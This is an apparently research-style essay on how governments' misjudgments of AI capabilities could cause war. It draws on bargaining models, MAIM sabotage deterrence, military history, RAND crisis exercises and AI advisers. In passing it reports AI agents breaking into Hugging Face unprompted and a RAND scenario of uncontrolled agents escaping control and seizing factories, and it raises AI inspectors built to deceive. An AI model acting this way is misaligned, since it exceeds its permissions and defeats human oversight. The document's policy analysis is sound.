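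Asking a rival whether it would fight is of limited help, because a country that means to back down has as much reason to threaten war as one that means to fight. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and that can cause the war it is trying to prevent.

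AI would be harder to assess than an army. An essay on LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, notes that satellites can show roughly how much computing power a country has, but not which algorithms it is running. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that governments will probably disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, because nobody can count AI the way they count aircraft or missiles. They add that after a secret cyberattack, one side could enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. The rival would be in Japan's position, since it could not prove its advantage without showing the victim what to repair.

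Disagreements about how much a new technology has changed the military balance could make leaders refuse a settlement that would have served them well. Suppose country A leads in AI and wants 60 percent of a new resource, such as the rights to build data centres under a treaty, because it thinks its software would win a war. Country B offers 50 percent because its generals think the software has changed little on the battlefield. Each government would consider the other's offer insulting, though both could be acting sensibly on their own estimates. Cotton-Barratt warned of a similar failure, in which two sides disagree about what is fair and each holds out for its own view until they end up at war.

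Leaders might also believe that they can't divide what is at stake, because only one country can be first to build superintelligence. Fearon doubted that the issues in a dispute are often truly indivisible. Governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that apparent cases of indivisibility are really problems of trust. For example, two countries could agree to share the benefits of a superintelligence that only one of them controlled, but the other would have to trust its rival to keep sharing them.

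### Fighting now for fear of later

Countries can also go to war when they agree about the odds. In a preventive war, a country attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Its rising rival has good reason to offer concessions to prevent the attack, but Fearon explained why these may not be enough. The rising country has a commitment problem, meaning that it cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. It can offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will want a better deal for itself, and no court can enforce the original agreement.

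In a simplified version of Fearon's model, A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight at the start, the winner keeps the prize for all ten periods, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Each has an even chance of winning today, so a war now is worth 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4 to B. If B waits, the most A can offer in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. After that, A will offer just enough to keep B from fighting.

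If B believes A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9, it expects 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0 in each later period. Waiting is then worth at most 1 to B, so it attacks. But if A's chance will really rise only to 0.55, B would get 0.35 in each of the nine later periods, and waiting would be worth 1 + 9 × 0.35 = 4.15. In that case, B would have gone to war because it overestimated how much A's chance would rise.

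| A's later chance of winning, as B sees it | B's share in each later period | Most B can get by waiting | B's choice (war now gives 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 4.60 | waits |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 4.15 | waits |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.70 | attacks |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 2.35 | attacks |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | attacks |

B chooses war once it expects A's chance of winning to reach about 0.57, so an expected rise of seven percentage points is enough to start the war. B loses very little from the mistake, getting 4 from war instead of 4.15 from peace. A loses much more, getting 4 instead of 5.85, so it has a strong reason to correct B's belief. But B has no reason to trust A's reassurances, because A would offer the same ones if its chance really were about to reach 0.9.

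B can have a motive to attack even if it does not fear an attack by A. As Fearon emphasised, the declining country fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. B also attacks if both sides wrongly believe that A will soon be dominant, so war does not require them to disagree.

An error can also prevent a war. If A's chance will rise to 0.9 but B expects it to rise only to 0.55, B waits and ends up with 1 instead of the 4 it could have had by fighting. The LessWrong essay makes the related point that openness might make a country more likely to attack, because learning more about its rival's AI could make it more frightened. Accurate beliefs prevent wars caused by mistakes, but not those caused by a real shift in power.

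Preventive motives seem to have been common. Fearon quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, though other historians would dispute some of these. According to Jagow's later account, Helmuth von Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance. Russia's army was growing, so the fear had some basis. But a preventive war usually changes the conditions needed to test the forecast behind it, so nobody can say whether Moltke was right about 1917.

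The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a clearer case of error. The American government argued that it had to act before Iraq's weapons programmes became more dangerous, but inspectors later found no active programmes. Historians disagree about how much this belief influenced the decision to invade. American leaders also expected an easy war because the United States was so much stronger.

### A rival's coming AI advantage

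A government might fight a preventive war over AI if it believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI. They question whether winning a race to AGI would allow complete domination, but a government that believes it would has a reason to attack, even if that belief is wrong.

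A government could easily come to hold this belief. The LessWrong essay puts the chance that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50 percent. Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may have meant to encourage American companies, but a Chinese official who took him literally would conclude that coming second would be a disaster. In late 2026, some well-known experts changed their forecasts by several years, mainly because of one report. If a government's estimate of its rival's future strength changed as easily, it could rise above or fall below 0.57 within months.

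Rendall and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that a preventive war over AI would happen. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the complacency that makes them neglect other dangers may also keep them from attacking. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues noted that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they thought that leaders might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

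The ten-period example supports the point about nuclear weapons. If each side lost more than 0.4 per period from war, B would get less than 1 by attacking. Even the worst peace gives B 1, so it would wait no matter how strong it expected A to become. This reasoning fails if B's leaders believe they can attack with little loss to themselves, or if they expect life under a dominant rival to be worse than the aftermath of a nuclear war.

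### Fear of a first strike

Leaders who doubted their second-strike capability would face a more immediate danger. Fearon compared two countries, each of which would gain by attacking first, to two gunslingers. Both gunslingers would rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and no sheriff can enforce a truce between them.

Suppose A would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first but only 0.35 if B did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A would then need at least 0.55 of the prize to refrain from attacking. B would need the same, so together they would need 1.1 times what there is to divide. Some agreements would still be better for both sides than war, but at least one side would gain by breaking any of them and striking first.

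Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 apparently had extreme ideas about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought such an advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer agreements are safe from a surprise attack. His argument from 1914 would be weaker in a takeoff, since leaders might face a crisis with weapons, or ways of finding submarines, that had not existed a year earlier.

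There are good technical reasons to doubt that AI will defeat nuclear deterrence, but a government could still lose confidence in its own nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues warned that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, predicts that a government that doubts its forces would take more risks with automation. It might rely on software to detect an attack, or give local commanders permission to fire. The article argues that countries that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to take these risks than the United States. Their precautions could then frighten their rivals, even if nobody had found any nuclear-armed submarines.

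### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists hope that countries could stop a rival's bid for dominance without a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks to degrade its training runs, and could eventually bomb its data centres. Because every country would expect this response, none would try.

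Hendrycks and colleagues thought sabotage was relatively easy and that MAIM already described the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommended that governments say clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside those centres. They also pointed out that governments have been tempted to launch preventive attacks before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

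Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which any country that launches a nuclear attack can expect a devastating reply. Governments can usually recognise a nuclear attack, though there have been dangerous false alarms. Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival gains the advantage, so it must recognise a dangerous AI project while that project still looks much like an ordinary commercial one.

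Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose a rival carries out 200 large training runs, of which 10 would bring it close to a decisive advantage, and analysts identify 90 percent of the dangerous runs but wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones. They would raise 28 alarms, 19 of them false, and miss one dangerous run.

Accuracy would probably be below 90 percent. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access, but outsiders still could not check METR's estimate of the pace of AI development at the company. A foreign intelligence service would have no such access, and its target would have strong reasons to mislead it. American officials misjudged DeepSeek even though the company had published a technical report.

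Deterrence could also fail if a country mistook an accident for sabotage. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expected sabotage might blame its rival. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the Chinese government might take that for sabotage too.

Rendall and colleagues added that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a determined project. The saboteur would then have to accept its rival's advantage or bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a country that wanted to slow its rival might be tempted to interfere there, and the two powers are already at odds over the island.

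MAIM still has advantages. Wrongly damaging a training run is a much less serious mistake than wrongly starting a war, and the victim can repeat the run. The threat of sabotage could also discourage secret projects, since each government would know that its rivals were watching for them. Sabotage seems likely to make mistakes less serious but more frequent. Whether it would make war less likely depends mostly on how often those mistakes escalated.

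### Would rational leaders fight because they disagree?

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational states. They illustrated their reasoning with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

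A naive Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6, because those numbers would usually beat or tie a random roll. But Bob reasons in the same way and will not play with less than a 4. If he agrees to play, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should decline with a 4. Bob should too. A 5 can then at best tie, so neither of them should play with a 5 either. That leaves only 6s, but two 6s tie and both players lose the fee, so nobody ever plays.

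By the same reasoning, a general who sees that his enemy is willing to fight should conclude that the enemy knows something he doesn't. Once both sides have lowered their estimates of their chances of winning, they should be able to settle. Fey and Ramsay extended the result to some leaders who reason imperfectly, such as those who take information at face value. But they also identified kinds of faulty reasoning that would let such wars happen.

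They assumed that a war happens only if both sides choose it. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar objected that this assumption lets one country impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their own model, one country makes an offer without knowing how strong its opponent is, and the opponent either accepts the offer or goes to war.

Suppose the opponent would win a war with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A strong opponent will then accept any offer of at least 0.6 of the prize, and a weak one will accept at least 0.3. If the first country offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 without a war. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when the opponent is weak, but a strong opponent fights, which leaves the first country with an expected 0.2. The low offer gives the first country more on average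 whenever the chance of facing a strong opponent is below 60 percent.

If the first country thinks that chance is 50 percent, it puts its own chance of winning at 45 percent on average. A strong opponent knows its own chance of winning is 70 percent, so the two estimates add up to 115 percent. The gap of 15 points is smaller than the combined costs of 20 points, so there is a division both sides would prefer to war. They still fight because the first country risked war to get better terms. The simple rule about gaps and costs therefore fails to predict some wars.

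Fey and Ramsay later considered models in which either side can start a war, in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011). They argued that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war in these models. The dispute is partly about what counts as the cause, since neither pair of scholars denies that a country with incomplete information may gamble and end up at war. Slantchev and Tarar's assumption seems more realistic for AI, because a country cannot prevent a rival's first strike by declining to fight.

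Fey and Ramsay's reasoning is still good advice for leaders, but new technology makes it harder to follow. An enemy's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength only if it understands its own position. Slantchev and Tarar observed that someone who thinks his opponent cannot see the truth will learn nothing from the opponent's confidence. In a takeoff, each government could reasonably suspect that the other does not understand the latest weapons. Surveys also show that national security officials are already overconfident. Fey and Ramsay's argument also does not apply to preventive wars, which can start even when both sides agree on their chances of winning.

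### Uncertainty as a reason for caution

Leaders who do not understand a technology may decide not to risk their countries' safety on it. The Texas National Security Review article makes this argument about nuclear forces. Armed services want weapons that work and that they can keep under their control, and an attacker who relied on untested AI to find every mobile missile would know how much could go wrong. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a computer warning of an American missile attack as a malfunction. He might have believed the warning if he had trusted the computer more.

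Fearon's model supports the argument for caution. Most leaders would prefer half the prize for certain to an even chance of all or nothing, and the more they dislike gambling, the less they will demand to avoid a war. Suppose a leader values a share of the prize at its square root. She would accept a quarter for certain instead of an even chance at the whole, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. Two such leaders with equal chances of winning could agree on any division between 25–75 and 75–25, even if war did no damage. For the same reason, Fearon thought that weapons that made total victory or total defeat more likely might make war rarer.

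But people are often most confident about a technology when they know little about it. According to the same article, they tend to overrate a new technology at first, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and only later judge it accurately. The article argues that the danger is greatest in the first stage, when commanders may believe that AI gives them a surveillance advantage and take more chances in a crisis. If each generation of weapons lasted only a year or two, armed services might seldom get past that stage.

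Uncertainty can instead encourage war when waiting is the gamble. In the ten-period example, suppose B does not know whether A's chance of winning will stay at 0.5 or rise to 0.9. Waiting is worth 4.6 to B if the chance stays the same and 1 if it rises, while war now is worth 4. B does better to attack if it thinks the probability of a rise is more than one in six. If B's leaders are risk-averse, their choice depends on which option seems riskier to them, and a war fought with familiar weapons may seem safer than a future in which a rival has superintelligence.

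Doubt about whether a new weapon works should make a leader slower to use it, but not knowing what a rival will have next year could make her quicker to attack, unless a war would clearly be ruinous.

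## What helps leaders understand new technology in time

Some armed forces have understood a new technology before they needed it in a major war. The US Navy learned much of what aircraft carriers could do from games and exercises in the 1920s and 1930s, and Britain worked out how to use radar before German bombers came in 1940. Both countries had people practise using the technology, sometimes before it was built, and they had years to do it.

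### Aircraft carriers

The US Navy's first carrier, *Langley*, was a converted coal ship that entered service in 1922. Officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, were soon playing war games with imaginary carriers much better than *Langley*. They moved model ships across a floor that represented the ocean, while umpires used tables of figures to decide which shells and bombs had hit.

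In *American and British Aircraft Carrier Development* (1999), Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles found that officers learned from the games to attack with as many aircraft as possible at once. Suppose a fleet can shoot down six aircraft in each attack. If 36 arrive together, 30 get through, but if they arrive in six groups of six, none do. A carrier's value therefore depended heavily on how many aircraft it could launch together.

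Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and tested this at sea. When an aircraft landed on *Langley*, his crews pushed it forward behind a barrier so that the next could land, instead of taking it below first. The ship went from operating fewer than 15 aircraft to carrying 42 by 1928. The Royal Navy had started with more carriers, but it kept taking aircraft below one at a time, and its ships carried fewer.

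The navy also held 21 large exercises, called Fleet Problems, between 1923 and 1940. In the January 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and sent about 70 aircraft against the Panama Canal at dawn. The umpires ruled that the aircraft had wrecked the locks and that enemy ships had sunk *Saratoga*, so officers saw what a carrier could do and how easily they could lose one. In a February 1932 exercise, carrier aircraft surprised Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning.

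The games prepared the navy less well than Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later claimed. He said they had prepared it for everything except Japan's suicide aircraft. But in December 1941 Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning, much as American carriers had in a 1932 exercise, and the fleet was not ready. Many admirals still expected battleships to decide the war. Japanese skill in night fighting also shocked the Allies, who lost four cruisers to it off Savo Island in August 1942. Still, the navy understood carriers well enough to win at Midway in June 1942, twenty years after *Langley* entered service.

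Japanese officers had also played war games, and one shows how a game can mislead. According to a Japanese officer's memoir, the dice in a rehearsal for Midway gave the Americans nine bomb hits, which sank two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, the presiding officer, cut the hits to three and ruled that only one carrier had sunk. American aircraft sank both carriers in the actual battle the next month.

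### Radar

In January 1935 a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, a chemist who had flown as a test pilot, began looking for ways to stop bombers. Robert Watson-Watt soon proposed radar. Hugh Dowding, who ran research for the air force, said he wanted to see it work before he paid for it. On 26 February, near Daventry, Watson-Watt's equipment detected radio waves reflected by a bomber about eight miles away, and Dowding then funded the work.

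Someone still had to get a fighter to the right place within minutes. In 1936, before the radar stations were ready, the air force began to practise this at Biggin Hill, south of London. Staff tracked a friendly bomber by other means, reported its position as if radar had supplied it, and directed fighters to it by radio.

Tizard suggested a simple rule. The controller draws a straight line from the fighter to the bomber and measures the angle between that line and the bomber's course. The fighter then sets off at the same angle, on the same side of the line, so the two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides. If both aircraft fly at the same speed, they arrive together at the point where their courses cross, and a faster fighter gets there first. Within months, controllers were regularly bringing fighters to the bombers.

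*Britain's Shield* (Zimmerman, 2001) describes how scientists and officers worked together to build Britain's air defence system around radar. Radar stations on the coast reported to a room where staff compared conflicting reports and passed a single picture to the controllers. The stations faced out to sea, so volunteers with binoculars tracked the raiders inland. Scientists watched the operators at work and changed the procedures when something failed. Germany also had good radar, in some respects better than Britain's, but had not connected it to its fighters in this way.

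The Battle of Britain came five and a half years after the Daventry test, and the system still had faults. On 6 September 1939, British Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes after a false alarm. The system worked badly at night until 1941, when fighters began to carry effective radar. Experts did not always help. Lord Cherwell, who later did not believe in the German rocket, joined Tizard's committee in 1935 and pressed for other ideas, such as mines hanging from parachutes. Two members resigned over the resulting quarrel, and the ministry re-formed the committee without him.

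The Biggin Hill trials are the most encouraging precedent for a takeoff, because they produced a usable method in months. The controllers only had to know what information they would get from radar, not how it worked. A navy could try something similar now by playing out a campaign in which a rival can detect half of the navy's submarines, though this only works for technologies that somebody has already thought of.

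### Informing the people who decide

Cotton-Barratt suggested producing good analysis of the strategic situation and making it common knowledge among decision-makers. If each government also knew what the others understood, they would be less likely to enter a crisis with incompatible estimates of who would win. He accepted that leaders who did not understand the situation might sometimes do less harm, but thought it unwise to rely on keeping them ignorant.

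One reader, JuanGarcia, objected that policymakers keep trying this kind of remedy in disasters because it is intuitive, although it does little. The reader cited a comparison of ways to influence public behaviour in a pandemic, which found that attempts to change people's knowledge and beliefs generally had negligible effects, while social support, practical skills and the removal of obstacles did more. Cotton-Barratt granted that this was a real question, but replied that a pandemic response has to change what the general population does, whereas preventing a nuclear war mostly depends on a few decision-makers, who are typically more receptive to arguments.

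Fifty officials are easier to reach than fifty million people, but there is less reason to think that they are receptive. Churchill and Roosevelt each met privately with Niels Bohr in 1944, and neither took his advice. Friedman's two-minute lesson made officials a little less overconfident, but only in a survey. The pandemic research suggests giving officials a way to act on what they learn, such as a procedure for checking an alarming report with the rival government. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to set up might be a place for that.

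Briefings could reach every relevant minister within weeks, and they address the most dangerous kind of error, which is misjudging who could defeat whom. Nobody has shown that briefings change decisions about war. Cotton-Barratt also thought a temporary pause in AI development could help if governments used it to reach a shared view of the situation, though progress might be more explosive afterwards, especially if some states kept working in secret.

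### Crisis exercises

RAND has run "Day After" exercises on advanced AI. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios by the autumn of 2025, and described their aim as preparedness rather than prediction. In each two-hour session, usually ten to sixteen people play the senior officials who advise the American president. Halfway through, the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

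*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should then move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents had escaped human control, the United States would instead need China's help at once to lock down networks, and it could hardly get that help while moving against China. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are taking over factories.

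A wrong guess in the first hour could therefore have led them to confront the country whose help they needed. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. Less than a year after RAND published these results, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the scenario look less far-fetched.

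*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six sessions that dealt more directly with the balance of power. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have built AGI and asks for government support. Players had to judge whether the technical claims were true and whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They also took options that could destabilise relations with China more seriously.

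Other exercises exposed similar gaps. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players disagreed about whether AI strengthened existing biological threats or changed them completely, based on ten sessions with 119 participants. Players in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* struggled to tell protest from foreign influence in time to respond. Canada's government has also held a full-day exercise, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

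These sessions are cheap and need no preparation, so a government could put its whole cabinet through several within a year. They mostly address errors about how others will use AI and how it affects the balance of power. There is little evidence that they work. In the four Robot Insurgency sessions, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and one group of twelve included only one. RAND's analysts recorded what players discussed and what they wished they had, but did not compare players' later decisions with those of people who had not played.

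The scenarios also leave out much of what would make a takeoff confusing. They are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the organisers tell players to assume that technology and world politics have otherwise changed little. The officers at Newport could correct their games using exercises at sea, but nobody yet has a similar way to check an AI crisis game.

### Testing the technology

Players in table-top exercises keep asking for an independent way to find out what an AI system can do. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for cyberattacks. The officials could not assess the model themselves, so they had to rely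 on what its developer chose to tell them. They also spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. In the second half, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had over the first developer.

In June 2026, Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, said that private American companies were creating the most powerful tools and "the government doesn't really even have the capacity to test them", according to Stanford. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommended giving more officials AI expertise and access. The voluntary accord of 2026 promises external auditors, but the companies hire them.

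Testing mainly corrects errors about what AI can do and when. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models, so other governments could start within a year. They would have to keep writing new tests, because leading tests often become too easy within two years, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes, and some models have been trained on the questions. A government can test its own companies' models and foreign ones that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's R1, but not those a rival keeps secret. Leaders also can't tell who would win a war from a test showing that a model can break into a power station's computers.

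Ministers can also ignore reliable test results. One remedy in the same RAND study is to decide in advance which results would force a review of existing plans. Its examples are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. A government using the second trigger would have to rely on companies' own figures. Anthropic's figure, for example, is for the share of its research that Claude leads, which is not quite the same as the share that Claude automates. Still, a minister who has agreed to a trigger will find it harder to explain away a result that meets it. It remains untested whether triggers or better test results lead governments to better decisions.

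### Groups that watch for surprises

The Tech Futures Lab, where Langan Riekhof and Lin work, looks for surprises that nobody has thought to test for. At its first retreat, in June 2026, security experts, technologists and other scholars wrote "what if" questions, such as what would happen if non-state groups had large numbers of uncrewed weapons. They also listed assumptions they thought might be wrong, including the idea that AI is a race between two countries. The Hoover Institution said the retreat was meant to explore plausible developments, not to make specific forecasts. The lab planned crisis exercises for technology executives later in the year.

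Langan Riekhof and Lin's most useful proposal is to have scientists and engineers work under a rival's constraints. DeepSeek's engineers worked around their shortage of advanced chips by writing software to suit the ones they had, an old technique that had fallen out of favour as computing power became cheap. An American team with the same chips and a year to work might have found the same solution. Groves might also have learned something by asking his engineers how they would build a bomb with Soviet factories and a description of the American one.

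They also want policymakers to have an official devil's advocate. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit for this after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973, but Hamas still surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. A government can have a devil's advocate and not listen to it, but one failure does not show that the idea is useless, since nobody knows how many mistakes the unit has prevented.

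Such groups mostly address errors about how a technology will be used and how it will spread. A government could set one up in a few months, though its members would need longer to earn ministers' trust. The Tech Futures Lab is too new to have a track record. Since it avoids specific forecasts, it will also be hard to judge later, unless it writes down which surprises it considered and which it dismissed.

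### Preparing for several outcomes

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, published in September 2026, starts from the view that nobody can yet tell which AI policy is right. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised the seven policies it compares. The United States could try to dominate AI, develop it jointly with China, or prepare through voluntary cooperation. It could seek a verified global halt, or stop its own most advanced work and threaten to destroy foreign programmes. It could leave development to the market, or, if all else failed, build protected settlements for survivors. The choice depends on five unanswered questions:

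| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to becoming too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI live together stably? | Build and use it | Restrain it or protect people in other ways |
| Can governments cooperate to hold AI back? | Agreed limits become possible | Only coercion could impose limits |
| Can one country gain a decisive strategic advantage? | The United States might act alone, if it could keep its lead | No country can dictate terms to the rest |
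| Can technology controls stop a rival's programme? | Threats to stop it become possible | Rivals can press ahead regardless |

In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) argued that a government loses options if it commits too early or too late. Chessen proposed that, until more is known, the United States fund things that several policies need, such as ways to monitor AI development at home and abroad, technology to verify agreements, and emergency plans.

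A simple example shows when it is worth paying to keep both restraint and racing open as options. Suppose danger is equally likely to be near or far. Restraint is worth 10 if danger is near and 2 if it is far, an average of 6. Racing is worth 0 if danger is near and 8 if it is far, an average of 4. A government that learned which was true before choosing would average 9, or 8 if keeping both options open costs 1. If it did not learn in time, it would have to settle for restraint and would average 5 after that cost. Keeping both options open is therefore better than choosing restraint at once only if the chance of learning in time is more than one in three, which it might not be in a fast takeoff.

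Pursuing some options can also make others harder. One stated aim of the strategy is to secure American geopolitical advantage, and a Chinese official could reasonably see preparations for that as a bid for dominance, which would make joint development harder. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought current American policy resembled acceleration, and compared it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

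In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict over AI by making the American AI industry more resilient. This related idea does more to calm fears of coming second. A country that expected to survive a rival's lead would have less reason to start a preventive war.

Both strategies limit the harm from mistaken beliefs, especially about timing and the balance of power, but don't make those beliefs more accurate. A government could write emergency plans within a year, but reforming its security institutions would take much longer. Faster procurement would similarly shorten institutional lag without correcting a mistaken belief. RAND published both proposals in 2026, and neither has been shown to improve decisions.

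### AI as an adviser

AI already does some of the analysis. Language models wrote most of the first draft of RAND's study of AGI forecasting, and human researchers then checked and revised the draft. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect AI to produce more scenarios and rerun war games in minutes instead of days or months, but give no measurements of whether this improves anyone's judgment.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast real events with a language model's help. People given a model instructed to reason like a superforecaster were about a quarter more accurate than a comparison group given a weaker model that made no forecasts. People given a model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen improved by about as much. An AI's help can therefore be useful even when the AI reasons badly, but users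 could not have told from their own improvement which kind of adviser they had. The study used models that are now old, and it did not test ministers making decisions in a crisis.

Simulations of war are harder to check. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay describes running a language model hundreds of times through imaginary wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. The model tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose a regional war, before its country's survival was at stake, and it usually kept the strikes limited. Keay found the same pattern in exercises with people. But he had given the model military doctrine and findings from war games, so the agreement comes partly from that material.

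Keay values such simulations for mapping how a crisis might unfold, not for predicting what will happen. A busy official could easily miss the difference. If a model used nuclear weapons in 30 percent of 10,000 runs, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. But that margin applies only to the model's behavior, and real leaders might use nuclear weapons 3 percent of the time.

AI advisers could start work immediately and help with every kind of error, most reliably where officials can check the answer. But ministries that used the same model could all make the same mistake. There is good evidence that AI advisers can improve forecasts in an experiment, but not yet that they improve a government's decisions about war.

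Cotton-Barratt hoped that AI would eventually go beyond advising leaders and inspect a rival's laboratory, reporting whether it had broken an agreed limit and revealing nothing else. Japan had no such way to prove its strength to Russia in 1904 without giving away its plans. But before relying on an AI inspector, each government would have to be sure that the other had not built or altered it to deceive them. Cotton-Barratt thought that governments were a long way from being able to trust such systems, and he expected the risk of war to rise before they could.
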